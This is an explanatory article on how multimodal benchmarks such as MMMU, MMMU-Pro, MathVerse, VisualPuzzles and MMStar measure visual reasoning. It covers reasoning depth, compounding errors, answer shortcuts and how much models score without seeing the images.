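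When MMMU was released, GPT-4V scored 55.7% and Gemini Ultra 59%. Leading open models such as LLaVA-1.5 scored about 34%, and guessing gives 24%. The human "experts" were 90 final-year students, who each answered 30 questions in their own subject and could use textbooks but not the internet. The worst scored 76.2% and the best 88.6%. GPT-4V came closest to the students in the humanities and social sciences, with 76.3%, but scored only 41.7% in technology and engineering. On the questions labeled hard it scored 31.2%, or about 0.1 after correcting for chance.

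### One item, from table to answer

One accounting item shows a company's trial balance, which is a table of its account totals. The question is what retained earnings (profits kept in the company) it should report. Solving it takes three kinds of work:

- **Perception:** read six amounts and match each to its label. They are retained earnings ($4,200), dividends ($8,000), revenue ($74,000) and three expenses ($5,600, $24,000 and $22,800).
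- **Recalled knowledge:** profit is revenue minus expenses, the retained earnings in the table are the opening balance, and the closing balance is the opening balance plus profit minus dividends.
- **Inference:** add up the expenses ($52,400), subtract them from revenue ($21,600), then add the opening balance and subtract the dividends ($17,800).

The reasoning depth is about 4, counting reading the table as the first step. GPT-4V used the right formula and calculated the profit correctly, but for the opening balance it used $6,000, the figure for unpaid salaries two rows higher. Its response gave $19,600 and included a note that no option matched. When a multiple-choice response contains no valid answer, MMMU's scorer picks an option at random, so a response like this one still has a one-in-four chance of being marked correct.

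Reasoning depth varies widely between items. One shows the painting *Las Meninas*, and the question is where it originally hung. GPT-4V recognized the painting but lacked the knowledge that it had been in King Philip IV's study. A cost-accounting item requires four calculations in sequence: the total labor cost of three products, the overhead per dollar of labor, the overhead for one unit, and the full cost of that unit. GPT-4V answered this one correctly.

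### MMMU-Pro: three changes to the same questions

By 2024, GPT-4o had reached 69.1% on MMMU, but models could answer some of the questions without the image. One item requires labeling the five stages of a viral infection in a figure. A text-only Llama model replied that it could not see the image, then chose the option that listed the stages in their standard order, which was correct. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, made three changes to remove such shortcuts:

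1. **Filtering.** Four text-only models tried each question ten times. Yue and colleagues removed the questions that at least three of the models got right more than five times, and sampled 1,800 of the rest. Reviewers later cut another 70, mostly because the question had little to do with its image, which left 1,730.
2. **More options.** GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers, Claude 3.5 filtered them and people checked them twice. Most questions now have ten options instead of four.
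3. **Question inside the image.** Annotators photographed or captured each question on a screen, with varied fonts and backgrounds. The model receives only this picture.

The table shows accuracy after each change.

| | Original MMMU | Filtered, four options | Ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o, corrected for chance | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
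| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |
| Best human experts (estimated after the first column) | 88.6% | 88.6% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

Filtering lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points. That figure is imprecise because the two scores come from different sets of questions, but every model in the study scored lower on the filtered set.

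The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score by another 10.7 points, and about half of that drop came from fewer lucky guesses. If GPT-4o knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten, but its score with ten was 54.0%. Yue and colleagues found that models often pick the option closest to their own result instead of working out a definite answer, and this approach fails more often when more options are close to the right one.

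GPT-4o scored 4.3 points lower when the question was placed inside the image, while VILA-1.5-40B fell almost to the level of guessing. Difficulty reading the text was not the main cause of the drop for the stronger models. GPT-4o's transcriptions of the questions were 92.3% similar to the originals, and telling it to transcribe first barely changed its score. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B, both large open models, transcribed about equally accurately, but LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 24.0% and InternVL2-Llama3-76B scored 38.0%.

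The human scores for MMMU-Pro are less reliable than the table suggests. Yue and colleagues re-estimated them from the students' original answers instead of testing people again, and assumed that people would do equally well when the question was inside the image.

None of the three changes adds a step to the correct solution of an MMMU question, though offering ten answer options may force a model to finish a calculation that it could otherwise have estimated.

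### Current scores, and why evaluators disagree

MMMU-Pro is now saturated. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. With 1,730 items, each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points, which is too wide to separate the three models. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) leaderboard ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first at 90.6%, with eleven more models above 88%. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models.

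The two leaderboards are not directly comparable because Vals AI uses the four-option version and Artificial Analysis uses the ten-option one. GPT-4o's score of 64.0% on Vals AI's list is close to the 64.7% that Yue and colleagues found with four options, not the 54.0% they found with ten. Lucky guesses alone would be expected to raise a score of 89% with ten options to about 90.5% with four, so the difference in format could explain the entire gap between the leaders of the two lists. Neither leaderboard's figure is the official overall score, which averages the ten-option version and the version with the question inside the image.

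The evaluators also use different settings. Vals AI limits reasoning models to 16,384 output tokens, and a model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets the item wrong. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model produce as much output as its developer allows. It usually runs these models with some randomness in word choice, while Vals AI sets the randomness to zero. Cut-off or unreadable answers may explain why Vals AI lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.8%, which is worse than guessing, although Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%.

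Vals AI notes that the leading models score slightly above the best human experts' 88.6%, but those experts were students who earned that score on the original MMMU questions. Some of the models' remaining errors may also be due to mistakes in the reference answers. For example, one MMMU item is about four students' golf scores before and after a class. The reference answer is a test of two independent means, but scores from the same four people are not independent.

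### Moving information from the text to the diagram

Exam-style tests differ in how much of the problem a model can learn from the text alone. ScienceQA (2022) consists of multiple-choice questions, mostly at elementary and middle-school level, and some have no image. By 2023, the model CogVLM had scored 92% on the questions with images. MathVista (2023) covers mathematics in many kinds of images, including charts and photographs. *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2024) counts 19 of MathVista's 28 tasks as peripheral to mathematics.

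Zhang and colleagues suspected that models were solving visual mathematics problems mostly from the text. They took 120 problems from MathVista, MMMU and a geometry test and deleted any text that repeated what the diagram showed. Most models did worse with the diagram and the shortened text than with the full text and no diagram.

MathVerse rewrote 2,612 high-school problems in geometry and functions into versions that put more and more of the information in the diagram. It used high-school material so that gaps in advanced knowledge would not hold the models back. The table gives the share of correct final answers for the five versions that include a diagram, on a sample of 788 problems.

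| Version | What the text contains | GPT-4V | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Description of the figure, implied properties, measurements, question | 54.7% | 71.2% |
| Text-lite | Implied properties, measurements, question | 41.4% | 70.9% |
| Vision-intensive | Measurements, question | 34.9% | 61.4% |
| Vision-dominant | Implied properties, question | 34.4% | 68.3% |
| Vision-only | Nothing | 31.6% | 66.7% |

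An implied property, such as two lines being parallel, is one a person can usually see in the figure. Removing the description lowered GPT-4V's score by 13 points, although the diagram showed the same information, while people's scores hardly changed. The mathematics is the same in every version, so GPT-4V's fall from 54.7% to 31.6% must come mainly from difficulty reading the diagram.

The sixth version has the full text and no diagram. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that two models, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, scored more than 5 points higher on it than on the text-dominant version. These gains appear only when the score gives credit for correct intermediate steps. Both models gave fewer correct final answers without the diagram.

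EMMA (2025) covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding. It excludes problems that models could solve from the text and a written caption of the image, which leaves tasks such as working out the direction of a force from a drawing. The best models at its release scored well below people, even when they reasoned step by step. Filtering by caption removes more shortcuts than MMMU-Pro's text-only filter, but the physics and chemistry problems still require subject knowledge.

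### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has much harder questions, but most of them are text only. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. About 14%, or 350, require an image. In one of these, the model has to name the type of each stage in a drawing of a three-stage chemical reaction. This requires reading the structures, knowing the rules for such reactions and applying them in order.

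Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed on it, so low scores at release were partly by design. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 8.0%. GPT-5, which came out in 2025 after the questions were public, scored 25.3%.

HLE's overall score is a poor measure of visual reasoning, since a model could get every image question wrong and still score 86%. The newer HLE-Diamond gives images more weight: 272 of its 1,000 questions include them, according to Artificial Analysis. It also splits its questions evenly between "reasoning" and "knowledge", although an expert-level reasoning question may still depend on facts few people know.

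### What an exam score reveals about reasoning

Many exam questions require inference. When Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step on MMMU-Pro, its score rose by 14.5 points in technology and engineering and by 8.2 in science, but by only 1.6 in art and design. If the engineering questions mostly tested recall, writing out the steps would probably have helped much less.

Mixing knowledge with reasoning also makes exams more realistic. An accountant has to know what counts as retained earnings and calculate the figure correctly, so a test that required no accounting knowledge would be a poor guide to how well someone could do that job. Yue and colleagues argue that an expert-level AI would have to score well on MMMU, but that a high score would not be enough to prove expertise.

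The score combines abilities that can fail separately. A model that misreads the trial balance, one that doesn't know the formula and one that subtracts incorrectly all get 0 for the item. A model can also get full credit without seeing the figure, as the Llama model did when it labeled the viral infection, or by reaching the right number through faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues found partly or wholly incorrect reasoning behind correct answers in 15.3% of cases on the text-dominant version of MathVerse, though GPT-4V graded its own solutions.

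Researchers can classify a model's errors by reading its working, but the categories overlap. Experts attributed 35% of a sample of 150 GPT-4V errors on MMMU to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. In one case, GPT-4V saw the double circles in a computer-science diagram but did not know that they mark an accepting state. The experts counted this as missing knowledge, although it could also be classed as a failure to read the diagram. In a similar analysis of 60 GPT-4o errors on MMMU-Pro, with the question inside the image, researchers attributed 46% to reasoning. Both the model and the questions had changed, so the higher share could mean that MMMU-Pro demands more reasoning or that GPT-4o made fewer errors of other kinds.

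## Why do the standard tests say little about multi-step reasoning?

Most items in the tests described so far require only a few inferences that build on one another. A model can therefore score close to 100% without completing a long chain of inferences, and the few items that require one have little effect on the average.

### Counting dependent inferences

The reasoning depth of an item is the number of inferences in the longest chain in its solution, where each inference uses the result of the one before it. If an item has several valid solutions, the shallowest one sets its depth, because a model can use that one.

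Researchers who write multi-step questions define them in similar ways. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a set of questions whose evidence is spread across texts and pictures, defines a question's length as the largest number of steps between any piece of evidence and the answer. *HopChain* (2026), a method for generating training questions, requires earlier steps to identify the objects or conditions that later steps depend on.

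A solution can have many more steps than its depth, as in CLEVR. The best direct evidence on the standard tests is a count of all steps. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,340 items from eight datasets, including MMMU-Pro, CharXiv, HallusionBench and MM-Vet v2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out the necessary steps for each item, and people corrected them. Items averaged 4.17 steps, of which 2.52 involved reasoning, 2.08 perception and 0.63 knowledge (some steps involved more than one). The average depth is therefore at most 4.17 and probably lower. Huang and colleagues chose items for variety, so their figure does not describe any single benchmark, but it is consistent with the depths of 1 to 4 estimated above for most of the example items.

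Tests that require more reasoning steps often require more knowledge too. According to *MMhops-R1* (2025), older knowledge-based question sets typically need one visual step and one or two text steps. Its own dataset needs three or four steps, but every item also requires facts from outside the picture. *CrossModalQA* averages 3.5 steps, including identifying what a picture shows.

### Four conditions, applied to one picture

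CLEVR came close to being a pure multi-step reasoning test. To see how the four conditions for such a test apply to single items, imagine a picture of sixteen large squares, each with a letter and an arrow:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ↓ | B → | C ↓ | D ← |
| E → | F ↓ | G ← | H ↑ |
| I ↓ | J ← | K → | L ↑ |
| M → | N → | O ↑ | P ← |

A shallow question might be which way the arrow in square K points. A deep one might be which letter you reach if you start at A and follow the arrows for ten moves. The path is A, E, F, J, I, M, N, O, K, L, H, so the answer is H.

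| Condition | Direction of the arrow in K | Letter after ten moves from A |
|---|---|---|
| Many dependent inferences | No, the depth is 1 | Yes, the depth is 10 |
| Little specialist knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Easy perception | Yes | Yes, although the model must read ten arrows |
| No shortcut | Yes | Nearly |

The deep item has a depth of 10 because the result of each move determines which arrow to read next. Asking how many arrows point down requires looking at all sixteen squares, but no look depends on another, so the depth is only about 2, with one step to find the arrows that point down and another to count them.

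The last entry is "nearly" because the task has a small shortcut. If the squares were colored like a chessboard, every move would lead to a square of the other color, so ten moves must end on the starting color. That leaves eight possible letters, and a model that used this shortcut could guess correctly 12.5% of the time instead of 6.25%. A test designer could allow for this by using 12.5% as the guessing rate when correcting for chance.

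*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) applies some of these conditions in its benchmark, VisReason, which excludes items that a model could answer from the text or the picture alone, and items that need outside knowledge. These filters remove shortcuts and reduce how much a model needs to know, but they don't require a minimum number of reasoning steps. VisReason's ten categories range from basic perception to abstract inference.

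### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. It completes a chain of n steps with probability:

pⁿ

At 95% per step, that gives 60% for 10 steps and 36% for 20. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Since pᴴ = s, taking logarithms gives:

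H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column of the table uses s = 50%, rounded up to a whole step.

| Accuracy per step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% | 693 steps |

A test with short items makes models look more alike than they would on long tasks. Models with per-step accuracies of 95% and 99% are only 4 points apart on one-step items but 46 points apart on 20-step items. The difference between 99% and 99.9% would amount to about nine answers on a test of 1,000 one-step items, yet the better model could complete chains ten times as long.

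### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that an error on one step does not affect the next, and that a model never corrects a mistake. None of these assumptions holds for real models, which sometimes do worse than the formula predicts and sometimes better.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a text-only task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model receives a list that assigns a number to each word. It then receives one word per turn and must keep a running total of the words' numbers. The models had to answer without thinking first. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, half the runs would have stayed error-free for almost 69 turns.

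To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the earlier turns. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. For these models, pⁿ overestimates the chance of getting every step right, because accuracy falls as the task goes on and past mistakes make new ones more likely.

Models that produce reasoning before they answer were largely unaffected by their past mistakes. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. These steps were look-ups and additions in text, so the results are weak evidence of how many steps the same models could carry out with a picture.

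Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model is 99.9% accurate on 19 steps and 50% accurate on one, its average accuracy per step is 97.4%. That average predicts a 59% success rate over the 20 steps, but the true rate is 49%. In a checkers puzzle from *LEAD* (2026), a few moves were much harder for models than the rest. Making the models work out eight moves ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves but improved both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on the hardest ones.

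If a model checks its work and corrects a share r of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 95% and r = 50%, success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. Researchers disagree about how often models can do this without outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, reports that early findings of unreliable self-correction still stand, though later findings were more favorable under narrower conditions. In one comparison of three models, the strongest corrected only 16.7% of its errors. If that rate held for single steps, success over 20 steps would rise from 36% to about 43%.

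Finally, a model can get a step wrong and still give the correct answer. On four-option items, a model that completes 36% of its reasoning chains correctly and guesses on the rest would score about 52%. The formula shows why small error rates matter on long tasks, but it can't predict a particular model's score.

### What an average hides

Even if a benchmark contains some deep items, its overall score may reveal little about them. Let d be the share of deep items, s the accuracy on the shallow ones and D the accuracy on the deep ones. The overall score is:

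(1 − d) × s + d × D

The table assumes that 5% of the items are deep.

| Model | Shallow items | Deep items | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% | 90.3% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| C | 95% | 100% | 95.3% |

Model A fails every deep item but still scores about 90% and ranks above model B, which is far better at long chains. The difference between failing every deep item, as A does, and solving them all, as C does, is only 5 points.

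Publishing a separate score for the deep items would help only if there were enough of them. A benchmark with 1,000 items would have 50 deep ones, and the 95% confidence interval around model B's 60% would extend nearly 14 points either way.

The 5% is an assumption, since suites such as MMBench and SEED-Bench label their items by ability and not by depth. A larger share would weaken the argument. If 5% of the items are deep, a model could score 89% without solving any of them. If 20% were deep, it would have to solve at least 45% of them to reach 89%, even if it got every shallow item right. MMMU-Pro, where the leading models score about 89%, may well have a larger share of deep items than the broad suites do, because some exam problems need several calculations in a row.

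### VisualPuzzles: reasoning with little knowledge

Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) built *VisualPuzzles* to measure reasoning separately from specialist knowledge, and excluded items that needed advanced mathematics or specialist facts. The test has 1,168 four-option items, and more than half of them have pictures as options. They took the items from the logic section of the Chinese civil service exam (224), textbooks and online sources (210), and three existing datasets (734), and rewrote many of the questions.

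Seventy college-level volunteers each solved some of the puzzles without outside help, taking 78 seconds per puzzle on average. The median volunteer scored 75.0%. The volunteer at the 5th percentile scored 57.5%, slightly above the 57.0% scored by o4-mini, the best model when the test came out. The table also shows a 2026 model for which *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) reports scores by category.

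| Kind of reasoning | Items | Task | Median person | o4-mini | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 262 | Follow a rule or procedure | 88.0% | 65.3% | 77.1% |
| Analogical | 211 | Compare the relations within pairs | 66.0% | 68.7% | 63.0% |
| Deductive | 200 | Draw a conclusion from premises | 80.0% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Inductive | 209 | Find the rule behind a pattern | 50.0% | 33.0% | 38.8% |
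| Spatial | 286 | Work out positions, shapes and turns | 90.0% | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| All | 1,168 | | 75.0% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

To measure how much knowledge the items require, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o list the facts behind 50 items from VisualPuzzles and 50 from MMMU. Two people then checked and corrected the lists. VisualPuzzles items required an average of 1.1 facts each, and MMMU items required 3.9. One MMMU list included a theory of how investments are priced, while one VisualPuzzles list included the definition of distance. The sample is small, but the difference is large and fits how the two tests were made.

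Song and colleagues then tested whether models could recall these facts. Across open models, the correlation between the share of facts recalled and the benchmark score was 0.8 for MMMU and 0.4 for VisualPuzzles. The researchers conclude that success on VisualPuzzles depends less on knowledge than success on MMMU does. Part of the difference may be a statistical effect, because many models recalled over 90% of the facts for VisualPuzzles, and a quantity that varies little between models tends to correlate weakly with anything else.

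The evidence that VisualPuzzles requires more reasoning than MMMU is weaker. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote step-by-step solutions to 200 items from each benchmark, and a language model helped to classify the steps. On average, 82.1% of the steps were logical inferences on VisualPuzzles and 71.5% on MMMU. The gap is modest, and these percentages don't measure how many logical steps a solution contains, since 4 out of 5 is the same share as 16 out of 20. The prompt also told the models to use formal logic, which may have affected how they divided their solutions into steps.

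The difficulty labels suggest that many of the puzzles need only a few reasoning steps. Annotators solved 46% of them in under a minute, and only 15% took more than five minutes or went unsolved. One easy item, with a depth of about 2, shows a picture with seven squares and asks how many more triangles than squares there are. Puzzles that take longer to solve do not necessarily need more steps. Of the 178 hard items, 127 are inductive puzzles with pictures as options, and a person may spend minutes looking for the rule in such a puzzle and then apply it in one step. So although VisualPuzzles meets the condition of requiring little knowledge well, it only partly tests depth.

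Song and colleagues examined how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, used answer options. On MMMU, it worked from the options in 70.7% of cases, often ruling some out without solving the problem. On VisualPuzzles, it worked from the options in 27.5% of cases when they were pictures and 1.7% when they were text. These figures come from one model, but they suggest that elimination can replace part of the inference on exam questions.

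### Scores on VisualPuzzles in 2026

Newer models have nearly reached the human median of 75%. Jin and colleagues list 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is within the margin of error of the median (±2.5 points), and 67.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash. With tools for inspecting the image and running code, GLM-5.3-Flash rises to 75.1% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from 61.6% to 75.0%. These comparisons don't include the leading models of late 2026, such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

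Part of the apparent progress may come from different test settings. Song and colleagues measured 49.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports 61.5% for the same model.

Baidu's report also has MMMU-Pro scores for the same models, which makes it possible to compare the rankings.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | VisualPuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 71.5% |
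| GPT-5, high effort | 78.4% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 61.5% |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 68.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 68.3% | 57.0% |

GPT-5 scores almost 10 points higher than ERNIE 5.0 on MMMU-Pro but 7 points lower on VisualPuzzles. VisualPuzzles has 1,168 puzzles, so the 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which puzzles were chosen. A good score on an exam like MMMU-Pro therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on puzzles that need little knowledge, although Gemini 3 Pro leads on both benchmarks.

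The average also hides large differences between kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 points below the median person overall, but it scored above the median on deductive puzzles and 42 points below it on spatial ones.

### Objections to this criticism

The broad suites were mostly not designed to measure long chains of inference. MMBench and SEED-Bench cover many abilities at low cost, and the criticism applies to how people interpret the scores rather than to the tests themselves. Developers and readers can easily take a high score as evidence of reasoning, since MMBench classes 36% of its items as reasoning and MMMU has the word in its full name. But a model can score very differently on another test. *Genesis* (2026) lists GPT-5 at 84.2% on MMMU and 2% on ZeroBench, a set of visual questions deliberately chosen to defeat the models of the time. That selection explains much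 of the gap, but the MMMU score alone would not have suggested such a weakness.

A more serious objection is that pure tasks may predict little about useful work, since few jobs involve following arrows across a grid. Song and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles may not represent real situations well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PuzzleWorld* that open-ended puzzles, in which the solver must first work out what the problem is, resemble scientific discovery and investigative work. *PuzzleWorld* also reports improvements that carried over to other visual reasoning tasks. This is some evidence of wider relevance, but those tasks are still tests, and puzzles can resemble scientific work without their scores predicting success at it.

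Items taken from a job are probably better for predicting performance at that job, but a pure test is more useful for finding out why a model fails. When a model fails the GDP.pdf item on bereavement leave, for example, the cause could be reading, knowledge or inference. A failure on an item that requires little besides inference has fewer possible causes.

No visual test can entirely remove the need for knowledge and perception. Knowledge is the smaller problem of the two for VisualPuzzles. If a model knows 90% of the facts and an item needs 1.1 of them on average, missing facts should affect only about 11% of items. GPT-4o failed 59% of the items, so most of its failures must have other causes.

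Perception errors are harder to rule out as a cause of low scores. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2026) attributes about 80% of model failures on three sets of abstract puzzles to perception. On VisualPuzzles, Jin and colleagues attributed 54.8% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's errors to perception. Song and colleagues had earlier attributed only 21% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors to perception, plus 17% to spatial understanding and 56% to reasoning. The two analyses used different models and categories, so the higher figure doesn't show that perception has become a larger problem. Still, both found enough perception errors that a low score on a puzzle test is not enough to conclude that a model reasons badly.

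A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If a model reliably reaches the right square after ten moves and had no shortcut, it must have read the arrows and kept track of its position. To explain a low score, researchers can ask the model about each arrow separately or give it the same grid as text. If it reads every arrow correctly but still ends up on the wrong square, poor visual perception is unlikely to be the cause.

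## How much of a score can be earned without seeing the image?

A correct answer is evidence of visual reasoning only if the model needed the image to find it. A blind control measures how many questions a model answers correctly without the images. Strong models correctly answer about half of the questions in MMMU and MMMU-Pro this way, roughly twice what guessing would give. Part of every blind score is luck, and part can come from reasoning well from the text.

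### Routes to a blind answer

The most obvious way for a model to earn points without seeing the image is to already know the answer. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about a picture that asks for the capital of Nebraska. They suggest asking instead for the capital of the area highlighted in the picture. Some questions, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contain their own answer.

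A model can also rule out implausible options, and Chandak and colleagues' options-only model did not need the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, therefore has two controls, one without the image and one without the question.

Questions that software writes from templates often have lopsided answers. VSI-Bench asks about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. These patterns work like the language priors in the first VQA dataset.

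Finally, contamination lets a model recall an answer that was in its training data. A correct answer given without the image doesn't show which of these methods the model used.

### MMStar: gain and leakage

Chen and colleagues gave eight language models only the text of six benchmarks. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, at least six of the eight models answered correctly.

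They then compared three scores on the same benchmark: the vision-language model's score with images, its score without them, and the score of the language model it was built from.

multimodal gain = score with images − score without images

multimodal leakage = max(0, score without images − score of the original language model)

The leakage measure is based on the idea that training on images should not make a model better at answering without them. If it does, the training data may have included the test items. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without, a gain of only 1.2 points. The language model it was built on scored 25.7%, so Sphinx-X-MoE's leakage was 17.9 points.

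Leakage can overstate contamination, because a language model may score low partly by refusing to answer or using the wrong format. When Chen and colleagues added two example questions to the prompt, the score of Sphinx's original language model rose from 25.7% to 35.1%. Using the higher score as the baseline would cut the leakage by more than half, to 8.5 points.

The MMStar benchmark has 1,500 items from existing tests. It excludes any item that more than two of eight language models answered correctly, and people reviewed the rest. GPT-4V had the best score in 2024, at 57.1%.

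### *Mirage*: removing the images without telling the model

Models often describe an image even when it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a nonexistent photograph of a crowd.

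The researchers then removed the images from six benchmarks but left the prompts unchanged, including the instruction to answer from the image. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU-Pro, two video tests and three medical or biological ones. On average across the benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

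These percentages count lucky guesses as accuracy. In an extreme case from *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA scored 94% on yes/no questions with the picture and 50% without it. It kept 53% of its accuracy only because it answered "no" every time without the picture, which scores zero after correcting for chance. The radiology test VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks in *Mirage*, also consists of yes/no questions.

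For MMMU-Pro, Asadi and colleagues published enough figures to make the correction. They used its four-option version, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |

Asadi and colleagues stress that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. After the correction, this is true on MMMU-Pro only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, a third to a half of the corrected score is a lot to earn without images on a benchmark whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

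The wording of the prompt also affects the blind score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in 5. They infer that a model which assumes an image is present uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. The model might also put less work into a question when asked to guess. Either way, a blind control can underestimate how much of a test a model can answer without the image if the model is told that the image is missing.

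### A chest X-ray model that never saw an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier vision-language models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average. The original language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test.

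This result is strong evidence that ReXVQA is a poor test of reading X-rays, but weaker evidence about the frontier models, which may not have trained on ReXVQA's questions and so may not have learned the same patterns.

### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues proposed a filter called B-Clean to compare models on questions that need the image. They run every model without images and remove each question that at least one model answers correctly. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 1,302 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, or 75%.

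Guessing alone would produce much of that, even on a test where every question required the image. If three models guess independently on four-option questions, at least one of them is right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58). The filter would therefore remove more than half of such a test, and each added model would increase the share removed.

A model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would score 0 on the remaining questions. The three models scored 67% to 73% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so they clearly do use its images. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options per question, they scored only 15% to 23%, compared with 62% to 69% on the full test. Their full-test scores on MicroVQA seem to depend heavily on the text.

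The filter also changed some rankings, though not always by a meaningful amount. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro by 1.1 points, but with 428 questions the confidence interval extends more than 4 points either way.

### Why training allows blind answers

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behavior to the training objective. During training, a model's loss is low when it gives the right answer a high probability. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best possible model that ignores images then differs from the best possible model that uses them by:

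extra loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose the answer to a certain kind of yes/no question is "yes" half the time, and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image adds 1 bit to the model's average loss per question. If the answer is "yes" 90% of the time, ignoring the image adds only 0.47 bits. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains from learning to use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so they don't teach the model to decline to answer in those cases.

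### Training a blind model on the test itself

A blind control shows what a model can already answer without images, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the test itself. Brown and colleagues measure the latter by cross-validation. They split the test into five parts, train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers of four parts, and then have it answer the fifth without images. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so no model answers a question it trained on.

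The table compares the results with the same model's blind score before this training. The scores are mostly the average probability the model gave to the right option, with partial credit for close numerical answers. The gains use unrounded figures.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
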